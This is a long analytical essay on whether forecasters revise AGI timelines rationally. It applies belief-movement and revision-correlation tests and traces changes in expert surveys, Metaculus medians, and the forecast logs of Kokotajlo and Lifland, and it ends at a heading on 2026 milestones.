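Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned the martingale property into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure belief movement by squaring each change in a stated probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half and is zero when the forecaster is certain. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in this quantity between two dates. They prove that for a rational forecaster, belief movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average, so someone who changes her mind a great deal should also be learning a great deal.

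The proof is short. Consider a single revision from *p* to *q*. Movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

When the forecaster states *p*, the factor 2*p* − 1 is known, and the expected value of *p* − *q* is zero by the martingale property. So the expected difference is zero for each revision and for any series of them. If the forecaster eventually learns the answer, her uncertainty ends at zero, and the expected movement over the whole series is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her first forecast.

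Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and a person who states the probability that both will land heads.

| Tosses (each 1 in 4) | Stated probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which is the initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4. Any other way of learning about an event with a prior of 1/4 would give the same average, however many steps it took.

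The formula also shows that excess movement is positive when a person at 75% or 25% tends to move toward 50%. Overreacting to news can cause this, as can forgetting the evidence behind one's earlier view. Underreacting to news, or exaggerating the evidence for one's present view, produces too little movement. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a forecaster who forgets 5% of her accumulated evidence (measured in log odds) at each step moves 14% too much, and one who forgets 15% moves 66% too much.

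Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who made 593,218 probability assessments of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%, and about 64% of the forecasters showed some excess. Excess movement seemed to be a stable trait, since people who moved too much in one half of a year tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made more assessments than average. Random reporting errors could explain the result only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for someone whose real belief was 50%. These figures come from the 2019 working paper; the final version is Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

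### What the test can say about one forecaster

A hypothetical forecaster is asked five times for the probability of AGI by a fixed year and answers 30%, 40%, 50%, 45% and 60%. The squared changes are 0.01, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.0225, which add up to a movement of 0.045. Her uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.24, so her uncertainty reduction is −0.03, and movement exceeds it by 0.075.

That doesn't mean she failed the test, because the equality holds only on average, and a rational person moving from 30% toward 60% passes through 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. Starting at 30%, she should expect total movement of 0.21 by the time the answer is known, and her 0.045 so far is about a fifth of that. Based on simulations, Augenblick and Rabin suggest running their main test only on data with total movement of at least 3, which would take about 67 series like hers. Forecasts of the same event from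 67 experts would not be enough, because the experts would all be reacting to the same developments. Augenblick and Rabin had almost 300 events, and still allowed for correlated errors within each event and each person.

A single series of forecasts can fail the test if it moves enough. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a forecaster starts at 50% and updates correctly, total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. They believe, based on numerical work, that the true cutoff is closer to 1.31. Movement is the sum of squared changes, so a swing of 50 points adds 0.25. Reaching even the lower figure would take more than five such swings, and no published AI timeline comes near that.

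Too little movement in one series of forecasts doesn't prove that the forecaster is reasoning badly. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe, with a tiny chance of one each day and an even chance of reaching election day without one. If he never makes one, a rational observer's probability that he will win rises from 50% to 100% in steps so small that their squares add up to almost zero.

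Another limit of the test, which matters more for arguments about AI, is that a person who ignores a piece of evidence altogether still passes. Her probabilities look exactly like those of a rational person who never received it. Someone who paid no attention to scaling trends until 2024 and then updated correctly on everything she saw afterwards would show no excess movement. The test can detect some errors in processing information but not a failure to look for it, so it can't identify most cases of delayed recognition.

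Irregular records are another difficulty. Forecasters often speak up because they have changed their minds, so their logs leave out the periods when their views were stable. Augenblick and Rabin show that movement still equals uncertainty reduction on average over a complete series if the final outcome is known and added at the end, but the outcome for AGI is not yet known.

### Many small steps or a few large ones

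A rational forecaster's expected movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes in her probability, depends on where she starts and not on the size of her steps. If she starts at 50% and eventually reaches certainty, the expected total is 0.25. A single jump to certainty produces that total, as do 25 steps of ten points or 2,500 steps of one point.

Thomas Kwa calculates in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that if evidence about whether humanity survives AI arrived evenly over ten years, a forecaster who started at 50% and moved one point at a time should change her number four or five times a week. Few people update that often. One reader, who had been moving by five points every one to three weeks, calculated that from 50% he should make about 100 changes of that size in ten years, or ten a year, and concluded that he was probably updating too much. He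 attributed most of his changes to working out the implications of what he already knew. The martingale property doesn't account for this kind of thinking, because it assumes that the forecaster has already drawn every conclusion from her evidence.

Another commenter, whom Kwa calls Lawrence, objected that how a forecast should move depends on how the evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 50% chance, spread evenly over ten years, and expects no warning. Each uneventful week then lowers her probability by about a tenth of a point, and she makes a large revision only if the catastrophe happens. The two eventually agreed that both models are coherent, but that the one with no warning almost never describes a well-informed person. Kwa compares forecasts to the stock market, where weekly moves of 1% are routine and weekly moves of 10% happen a couple of times a decade.

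The martingale property permits both frequent small revisions and rare large ones, so how an AI timeline should move depends on how evidence arrives rather than on the forecaster's temperament. Somebody who follows the field every week and thinks progress produces steady evidence should mostly make small revisions, while somebody who thinks everything depends on one missing breakthrough should barely move for years and then jump.

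### Why dates are harder to judge than probabilities

The movement test needs probabilities, but most public AI timelines are dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that the test can't be extended to someone who reports only an expected value, such as next quarter's inflation rate. Any series of expected values, however erratic, is almost certain to occur under some possible flow of evidence. Suppose an expected value bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the outcome must be 0 or 1, a rational person would almost never produce that series. If the outcome could be ten billion or minus ten billion, a rational person could easily produce it, because a tiny chance of an enormous jump in the opposite direction can offset each bounce.

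The forecaster's variance determines how much she should expect her forecast to move. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the expected sum of squared changes in an expected value equals the expected fall in variance. In the two-scenario model from earlier, with 55% on the fast scenario, the mean date is about 2054, the standard deviation is about 27 years and the variance is about 710. The forecaster should therefore expect the squared revisions of her mean date to total about 710 before she learns the answer, which is roughly the total from seven revisions of ten years each. If an observer knew only that the date must fall between 2027 and 2110, the tightest limit he could put on expected movement would be about 1,500, or fifteen such revisions. If the forecaster gives any probability to "never", she has no finite mean date to test.

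Medians, the usual way to state AI timelines, raise the same problem of scale, and they also need not obey the martingale property. Suppose a forecaster puts 60% on AGI in 2030 and 40% on AGI in 2060, so her median is 2030. She is waiting for a research result that is equally likely to raise the 60% to 75% or lower it to 45%. Those average to 60%, as they should. But her median will stay at 2030 in the first case and move to 2060 in the second, so on average she expects it to be 2045. Her median of 2030 is still correct today, even though she can foresee an average delay of 15 years.

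A median date that swings about, or drifts in a direction the forecaster could have predicted, is therefore not evidence of irrationality on its own. To judge the forecaster, one would need her probability for a fixed year or her whole distribution. The movement test can be applied to a whole distribution by treating each possible date as a separate event and adding up the results. Economists have this kind of information for some forecasts. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, found strong evidence that professional forecasters' stated variances shrink as the date of the outcome approaches, as Bayesian learning predicts. Few people who publish AI timelines give enough detail for anyone to run the same test.

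### Revisions that predict the next revision

An older test checks whether a forecast's revisions have momentum. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. The latest revision of an efficient forecast therefore doesn't help predict the next one. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, the forecaster is responding to news gradually and could have moved further the first time. Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of his 51 tests.

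Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) studied about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982 and found that major forecasters took in new information slowly. The pattern was consistent with forecasters avoiding large, rapid changes because they disliked seeming inconsistent. The study also found possible signs that forecasters drift toward a consensus. People with published AI timelines have similar reputations to protect, so they might have the same habit, though economic forecasts from forty years ago can't show that they do.

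This test comes closer than the movement test to the idea of delayed recognition. If the forecaster who distrusts a chart of computing power and then gives in a little every January stated his forecast as a probability for a fixed year, it would rise by a similar amount each time, and an observer could predict the next rise from the last. The invented series above is less regular, with revisions of +10, +10, −5 and +15 points. One pair of consecutive revisions goes in the same direction and two pairs go in opposite directions, but three pairs are too few to support any conclusion. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, dealt with short series by pooling the revisions of forecasts for different events. Using this method on an AGI forecaster would require comparable forecasts by the same person about other things.

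AGI forecasts can also show momentum even when the forecaster makes no mistake. Under the constant hazard described earlier, the probability of AGI by a fixed date falls slightly each year that AGI does not arrive. In principle, each fall is balanced by a small chance that AGI arrives and the probability jumps to 100%. But AGI has not arrived yet, so the record of forecasts includes the falls without the jump.

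A survey average can also show momentum if respondents each react fully to the same news but do so in different months. Correlated revisions are therefore much better evidence of inefficiency when they come from one person.

The correlation test is also rather weak. Augenblick and Rabin simulated 100 series from people who slightly underreact to evidence. Their own test detected the underreaction 63% of the time, while a test for correlation between successive revisions detected it 14% of the time. They expect the correlation test to do better against some other errors, such as overreacting to news and then correcting the overreaction in the next period.

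### How accurate forecasters revise

These tests describe an ideal, while forecasting tournaments show how successful people revise in practice. The main evidence comes from *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), which used data from the Good Judgment Project, the winner of a four-year forecasting competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The paper analysed 515 people who worked alone on 481 geopolitical questions and could revise their probabilities at any time. To avoid circular results, it measured each person's revision habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other.

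They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared gap between 100% and the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that stays at 50% scores 0.5, and the worst possible forecast scores 2. An untrained forecaster with average habits scored 0.36. The table gives predicted scores for someone one standard deviation below or above average on each habit, with the other habits held at their averages.

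| Habit | Below average | Above average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1: score 0.39 | 2.8: score 0.33 |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points: score 0.33 | 31 points: score 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that merely repeat the last one | 1%: score 0.35 | 37%: score 0.37 |

Frequent, small revisions were associated with better forecasts. For comparison, an hour of training in probability improved the predicted score from 0.36 to 0.34. Superforecasters, an elite group, also revised often and in small steps. They made 5.1 forecasts per question, against 2.0 in the main sample, and changed their forecasts by 11 points at a time rather than 20.

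Atanasov and colleagues found that people who revised in small steps were mainly those whose first forecast was already good, so they had less to correct. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that others should revise in small steps. When the researchers took each person's track record into account, the association between step size and accuracy shrank to about a quarter of its former strength. Frequent revision was unrelated to the accuracy of the first forecast but was the best predictor of the accuracy of the last. The researchers also recalculated every forecast with larger or smaller revisions. Making the revisions 20–30% larger improved the final scores by only 0.3%, so on average people had moved by about the right amount.

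That seems to conflict with Augenblick and Rabin's finding of 20% too much movement in data from the same project, but the two analyses measure different things. The recalculation scored only the last forecast on each question, while belief movement counts every change along the way. A forecaster can therefore change their forecast too much and still finish with one that is roughly right.

### Weak news and strong news

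People seem to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 participants a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely it was that the card came from each deck. They varied the mix of suits to change how much a single card revealed. Almost everyone updated in the right direction. When the suits were nearly balanced, so that a card revealed very little, people reacted as if it were about twice as informative as it was. When the decks were lopsided, they reacted too little.

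Their explanation is that people can usually tell which way news points but are unsure how much it should count, so they treat most news as middling. In an earlier version of the paper, first circulated in 2021, they put the crossover at a deck with 64% of one suit, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 1.8. They also fitted a curve to the responses. According to that curve, people would treat a Bayes factor of 1.1 as about 1.16 and a Bayes factor of 10 as about 5.3. Someone at 20% who received the stronger evidence would move to 57% when she should move to 71%. (This applies a curve from a card game to an invented case, so it shows the direction of the error better than its size.)

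The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Basketball fans overreacted to baskets early in a game and underreacted to them late in it, when a basket is a stronger sign of who will win. The researchers also applied the movement test to betting on about 260,000 sporting events and to about 20 years of prices for options on the US stock market. In both, they found excess movement far from the outcome, but close to it, movement was generally no more than the fall in uncertainty would justify.

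Most forecasters expect AGI to be far off, and a typical week's news is weak evidence about when it will come. If the pattern carries over, people will revise their forecasts too much after product launches and benchmark scores and too little after strong evidence, so the same person could seem both excitable and slow. However, Augenblick and colleagues limit their theory to cases in which people pay attention to the evidence and can easily tell its direction. The direction of AI news is often hard to tell. When a model tops a difficult benchmark, it may mean that AGI is near, or only that the benchmark measured less than people had thought.

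### From months to decades

Atanasov and colleagues hoped that revision habits would help identify good forecasters on questions that take a long time to resolve, and gave the emergence of disruptive technologies as an example. But half of the questions they studied closed within 81 days. A forecaster on such questions soon finds out whether she was right and can adjust her habits over a hundred questions in a season, whereas nobody has learned from experience how to forecast the arrival of AGI.

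Small steps may also be a weaker sign of accuracy when a forecast spans decades. In the tournament, forecasters who updated in small steps also tended to make accurate first forecasts. That is plausible when the question is whether a president will leave office by May and there are past cases to count. AGI has no obvious set of past cases, and a first forecast could easily be wrong by thirty years. Someone who starts that far off will eventually need a large correction. If she makes it in small steps because good forecasters are supposed to, she will be wrong for longer.

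*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about accuracy at longer range. It examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists outdid generalists on nuclear proliferation, though not on every topic, and predictability declined with time at a rate that varied with the subject. The study deliberately used subjects that rarely change, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, whereas AI has changed a great deal over the periods that its forecasters have tried to predict.

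## How quickly have groups of experts changed their forecasts?

In the late 2010s, AI researchers' forecasts were getting later, if they were changing at all. The literature review in *Forecasting AI Progress* counts 19 surveys since 1972 that asked when human-level AI would arrive. Most of the surveys' combined dates fell between 2035 and 2050, but most of those from 2016 onward fell between 2040 and 2070. Different people answered each survey, and the definitions varied, so this shift is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

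### Researchers before ChatGPT

As far as Baobao Zhang's team knew, their 2019 study was the first to survey the same experts again. A separate, new group of respondents in the study gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, about 41 years away, compared with 42 years in the 2016 survey. By that measure expectations had hardly changed, though the new group was forecasting a milestone that was easier to reach.

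The 49 returning researchers' date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. About three years had passed between the surveys, so their timelines lengthened by about 11 years. The shift was not statistically significant, which Zhang's team attributed to the small sample.

Forecasts for particular abilities moved much more, and in the opposite direction. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while the 2019 respondents put that date at 2034. Respondents also became more optimistic about AI assembling any LEGO set and composing a Top-40 hit. Zhang's team suggested that the bestseller forecast might reflect advances in language models based on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Researchers as a group seem to have noticed the progress in language without concluding that human-level AI was any closer, which is consistent if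 writing was never the main obstacle.

AI Impacts ran its second survey in the summer of 2022, inviting authors from the same two venues as in 2016. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a combined date of 2059 for HLMI, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey by AI Impacts' method. Grace described the timeline as about eight years shorter, because HLMI had been 45 years away and was now 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, and the date itself had moved two years earlier. During that period, OpenAI released GPT-3 and several companies built much larger language models.

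For the other version of the question, about the automation of every occupation, the forecast moved decades later, from the 2130s in 2016, according to figures cited by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, to 2164 in 2022. Because the forecast for the first version moved slightly earlier, the surveys from 2016 to 2022 show no clear change in what researchers expected.

### The fall of 2022 on Metaculus

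Forecasters on Metaculus changed their forecasts before most researchers did. Hadshar, in an analysis written with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes notes that teams in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament wrote to explain their numbers. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 forecasting catastrophic risks and trying to persuade one another. According to one note, the Metaculus date for AGI had dropped by 15 years "in recent months", to 2042. According to another, the median for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone, had moved six years earlier during the year. By 31 October the AGI median was 2040.

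OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so it can't have caused this fall. The tournament team that mentioned the 15-year drop attributed it to several models, including GPT-3, LaMDA, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. It is unknown how much of the fall came from people who changed their minds and how much from newcomers with shorter timelines.

The tournament's forecasts, which also closed on 31 October, gave later dates. The superforecasters' median for what the organisers called advanced AI was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered this question. It asked for a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. 80,000 Hours treats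 this as the Metaculus definition, but the wording Hadshar gives has no robotics requirement. If anything, the superforecasters were forecasting an easier milestone than the Metaculus forecasters, yet their date was 20 years later.

The teams' notes show that they knew about the fall on Metaculus, the new AI Impacts survey and a recent shortening by Ajeya Cotra, who had built a well-known timelines model. One team thought it might be wise to defer to people who had put so much work into the question. This kind of influence makes different groups' forecasts less independent than they look. When several groups shorten their timelines in the same year, some members may be responding to developments in AI and others to the first group that changed its forecast.

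Superforecasters from the tournament gave a lower chance of AGI in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, even though the survey set a later deadline and ChatGPT had come out in the meantime. In the tournament, those who later took the survey had given a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In the follow-up, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The follow-up defined AGI as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the economy. It also had no prizes for accuracy and no discussion between forecasters. The change of definition is by far the most likely explanation for the lower figure, so the drop probably doesn't mean that the group had grown more sceptical.

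Another forecasting group, Samotsvety, did shorten its timelines around this time. In January 2023 it gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050, which puts the median at about 2042 if the probability rises evenly between those years. 80,000 Hours says these dates are considerably earlier than the group's 2022 forecasts. Samotsvety's members had spent much more time on AI than the tournament's superforecasters had, and 80,000 Hours thinks they were also more inclined from the start to think AI important.

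### Thirteen years in fourteen months

AI researchers shortened their timelines sharply between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The table shows the four AI Impacts surveys. Its last column gives the constant yearly hazard that would put the 50% point the stated number of years away, which allows a rough comparison between changes to shorter and longer timelines.

| Survey | Respondents | Venues | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | Equivalent hazard |
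|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 | 45 | 1.5% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2059 | 37 | 1.9% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 24 | 2.9% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 2042 | 18 | 3.9% |

Grace's first report gave 2059 for the 2022 survey, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and other sources that describe a 13-year shift use 2060. The difference doesn't affect the argument.

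AI Impacts reported that researchers' forecasts for two milestones moved earlier by one to five decades. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24. Grace and colleagues report that the date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116, which cut the wait from 142 years to 93. Respondents to the two versions of the question still gave very different dates, but both waits fell by about 35%.

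For the four venues added in 2023 to explain the whole fall, their authors would have needed to give a date of about 2034. This assumes that authors from the two original venues stayed at 2060 and made up half of the 2023 respondents, and it treats the combined date as a simple average. In this survey too, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of its method. If the added venues had more such authors, that would account for some of the fall.

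The added venues are unlikely to account for most of the change. Many of the same researchers publish at several of the six venues, so the newcomers were not a separate population. The *FAQ* adds that answers about the risk of human extinction stayed similar when the pool grew, though this is indirect evidence because a group with typical views on extinction could still have unusual timelines. There is stronger evidence from December 2024, when AI Impacts used the same six venues and the HLMI date came forward by another five years. A change of venues could not have caused that second drop.

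The surveys can't show how many individuals changed their minds, because different people answered each time. But most of the forecasts for specific tasks moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. For example, according to 80,000 Hours, researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, while those surveyed in 2023 expected it in 2025. In 2019 only the dates for specific tasks had moved, but by 2023 the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was moving too.

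### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, in a report titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. According to Portfolio, the survey's forecast gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of the automation of all occupations by 2098.

The newspaper calls the shift between 2022 and 2023 the largest, which is true of the dates, but the next shift was almost as large when measured by hazard, the equivalent constant yearly chance of HLMI. The hazard rose by about one percentage point between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and by about one more in the 14 months after that. Relative to its starting level, it rose by about a half the first time and a third the second. The date moved less the second time because the same rise in the yearly chance removes fewer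 years when the milestone is closer. A constant hazard simplifies how researchers think, but it fits the 2023 answers quite well. A hazard of 2.9% implies a chance of about 11% by the end of 2027, and the survey's combined forecast for 2027 was 10%.

These dates are also less precise than they look in a table. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against reporting only the 50% year. Its preferred summary pools the questions about tasks and occupations, and gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 50% year for HLMI alone is 2047, so including the answers about occupations lowers the chance to 20% at nearly the same date. A five-year shift is small compared with the 55 years between the 20% and 80% dates, and it is informative only because AI Impacts asked its questions in much the same way each time.

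Researchers gave the 2042 date before any of the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. The most recent figures come from a much weaker source, an online poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, says that 22% of them thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. The middle respondent therefore expected it between about 2029 and 2031. The poll defined AGI as matching one well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is far easier than beating human workers at every task, so the gap between the two forecasts doesn't measure a change of mind. In the same poll, 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so some respondents must expect that breakthrough soon.

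### The same people, nine months apart

LEAP can show how individuals' forecasts changed, but only for the one question it repeated, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists answered it in mid-2025 and again in the spring of 2026, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist spread their probability across the levels, and their expected impact is the probability-weighted average of the levels.

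According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, about two-thirds of the panel's original members in those groups. The experts' mean rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. An expert could produce a rise of 0.20 by moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, such as from "decade" to "century". The public's mean moved by only 0.07.

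Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier answer, a range that still covers some substantial changes, such as a move from 7.2 to 8.1. Another 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. Some of those who fell presumably became more sceptical, but people also give different answers to the same question for no particular reason, especially when they have to spread probability over ten levels. If this random variation pushed about as many people up as down, it could explain most of the large moves in both directions. Over a year of rapid AI progress, the panel shows a small general rise and little sign of mass conversion.

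The superforecasters narrowed their gap with the experts by about half, from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. They may have learned more because they had paid less attention to AI before, or they may have been influenced by the other panelists' answers, which they could see. Over nine months, their most common choice for the most likely level went from "technology of the decade" (38%) to "technology of the century" (43%).

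None of this measures a change in AGI timelines, since a person can expect AGI no sooner than before and still decide that AI short of AGI will matter more by 2040. The experts' AGI date of 2050 has no earlier answer to compare it with. It also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50/80). That happens in roughly 2057, halfway between the experts' 50% and 75% dates, so 2057 is the better number to compare with other groups' medians.

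The panel's forecasts can also be compared, more roughly, with those from the 2022 tournament, because the two projects asked similar questions. The tournament asked whether Bostrom would recognise AGI by a given year, and the panel asked whether a majority of its members would.

| Group | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | 21% | 75% |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | a little over 40% | 80% |
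| Experts, October 2022 | 46% | 85% |
| Experts, spring 2026 | 40% | 80% |

The 2026 figures for 2050 are calculated from the conditional medians, which were 2047 for the superforecasters and 2050 for the experts. The superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2050 roughly doubled, while the experts' fell slightly. The 2022 and 2026 forecasts came from different projects, which recruited different people and defined AGI differently. The 2026 panel's definition is demanding, which should have lowered its numbers, so the superforecasters' rise is probably real. The experts' fall is much less credible, because at most 15 experts answered the question in 2022. The superforecasters seem to have adopted a view that some experts already held four years earlier. Their probability of AGI by 2100 barely changed, so they changed their minds mostly about when AGI will arrive and very little about whether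 it will.

### Metaculus turns around

The Metaculus median kept falling after 2022, then rose. The table combines medians reported by 80,000 Hours and Hadshar with those in Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026. The median date for February 2025 is inferred from 80,000 Hours' statement that the median rose by two years over the next twelve months.

| Reading | Median date for AGI | Years away |
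|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 50 |
| October 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| February 2025 | 2031 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 |

The first fall brought the forecast date forward by about 30 years and the second by nine. In both cases, the time remaining until that date shrank to roughly a third of its previous length, so forecasters may have revised their view of the pace of progress about as much after October 2022 as before it. The second fall came in the period when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, and it overlaps with the large drop in the AI Impacts surveys. The first fall came before those releases, so a single product launch would not explain both.

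The later rise is small by comparison. The passing of a year would account for about half of the two years added to the median by February 2026, and by July the median had moved forward slightly again. The forecasters' lower quartile, the date by which they gave AGI a 25% chance, also rose by two years in the year to February, to 2029, so the whole curve moved, not only its most distant dates.

The turn is clearer in the question about weakly general AI. Its median was April 2027 in August 2025 and August 2028 by late July 2026. The date moved back 16 months in 11 months, so forecasters expected a slightly longer wait than before, even though AI systems had improved quickly on most measures that year. The written criteria may be part of the reason, because a system has to pass every test on a fixed list and somebody has to run those tests, however capable AI has become in other ways.

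The median for this question was in 2028 in both October 2022 and July 2026, but it moved into 2027 and back in between. The distance to it also shrank from more than five years to about two. Comparing only the two median years could therefore make it seem that forecasters had learned nothing from nearly four years of AI progress.

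## How have individual experts changed their minds?

Few experts have left enough dated forecasts for anyone to follow their views over several years. The main exceptions are Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, whose forecast logs the AI Futures Project publishes. In both logs, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, although several early entries concern something slightly different.

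### Kokotajlo's early drop

| When | Median date | Basis or recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | Lifland's inference from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | Lifland's inference from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A 50% chance of a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | No reason recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | He had joined OpenAI that year |
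| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | A conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | No reason recorded |

Kokotajlo's recorded median fell by about 40 years between 2018 and November 2020, then moved by only a few years over the next five. Much of the drop, which looks like a sudden conversion, comes from how Lifland filled gaps in the record.

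Lifland guessed the medians of 2070 and 2050 from Kokotajlo's probabilities for 2040, which rose from 30% to 40%. That rise takes a Bayes factor of about 1.6, which is modest for two years of following the field. The medians also depend on the shape of Kokotajlo's curve after 2040, which can't be inferred from the two probabilities. With a constant hazard, the probabilities would imply medians of about 2061 and 2047, a drop of 14 years instead of 20.

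The November 2020 entry is about the point of no return, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes as the time when human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change the outcome. This could come before or after AGI, so the entry doesn't show when Kokotajlo expected AGI.

The next entry, 2029, does refer to his AI timelines, though he gave the figure from memory in a later note. If that figure is right, he made a large change between early 2020 and August 2021, but a smaller one than the 40-year drop suggests. Assuming the same constant hazard, his early 2020 forecast implied a chance of about 22% by the middle of 2029, and raising that to 50% takes a Bayes factor between three and four. The log doesn't record whether the change took a week or a year, or why he made it. OpenAI released GPT-3 in the middle of 2020, which makes it an obvious candidate for the cause, but only because the dates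 fit.

Kokotajlo's later changes are smaller and better explained. His median dropped to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI. The log contains two dates for that, early and late 2022, so it is hard to say what he learned there. He then kept his median at 2027 for just over two years, so he must have become more optimistic about the speed of progress.

In February 2025 he moved his forecast to 2028 and credited Lifland and Jurkovic, who had estimated how long AI would take to go from beating benchmarks to doing real work. But he acknowledged, as experts rarely do, that the reason he gave may not have been what caused the change. He said he probably found their argument convincing because events such as a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had already shaped his intuitions.

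### Lifland's slower descent

Lifland's median came down in smaller steps. In 2021 his median was 2060, roughly the view Holden Karnofsky, a funder of AI safety research, had published. Lifland also discounted the opinions of people who work on AI at the time, because those who expect AGI soon are more likely to enter the field.

In July 2022 he moved his median to 2050 because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated language models' progress on two tests. These were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. His probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from something over 10% to about 20%. That increase requires a Bayes factor of at most 2.25, yet his median moved by ten years.

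By January 2024 his median was 2038, probably in part because of GPT-4, and by the middle of that year it was 2035. It moved to 2032 in December 2024, partly because AI systems had done better than he expected on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. By April 2025 it was 2031.

In July 2025 he reversed direction and moved his forecast later, to 2033. He cited corrections to the group's model and "downlift", apparently a reference to METR's finding that experienced programmers had worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. By November he had moved his forecast to 2035, where it remained in January 2026.

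In 2021 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were 31 years apart. By April 2025 the gap was three years, almost entirely because Lifland had moved. His gradual shift does not independently confirm Kokotajlo's earlier view. People with shorter timelines probably influenced Lifland, and Kokotajlo lengthened his timelines in 2025 because of an argument that Lifland helped to develop.

### Three milestones in 2026

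Both men shortened their timelines during 2026. The Automated Coder only needs to replace a company's software engineers, so it should come before AGI. Dates for the two milestones therefore need separate columns.

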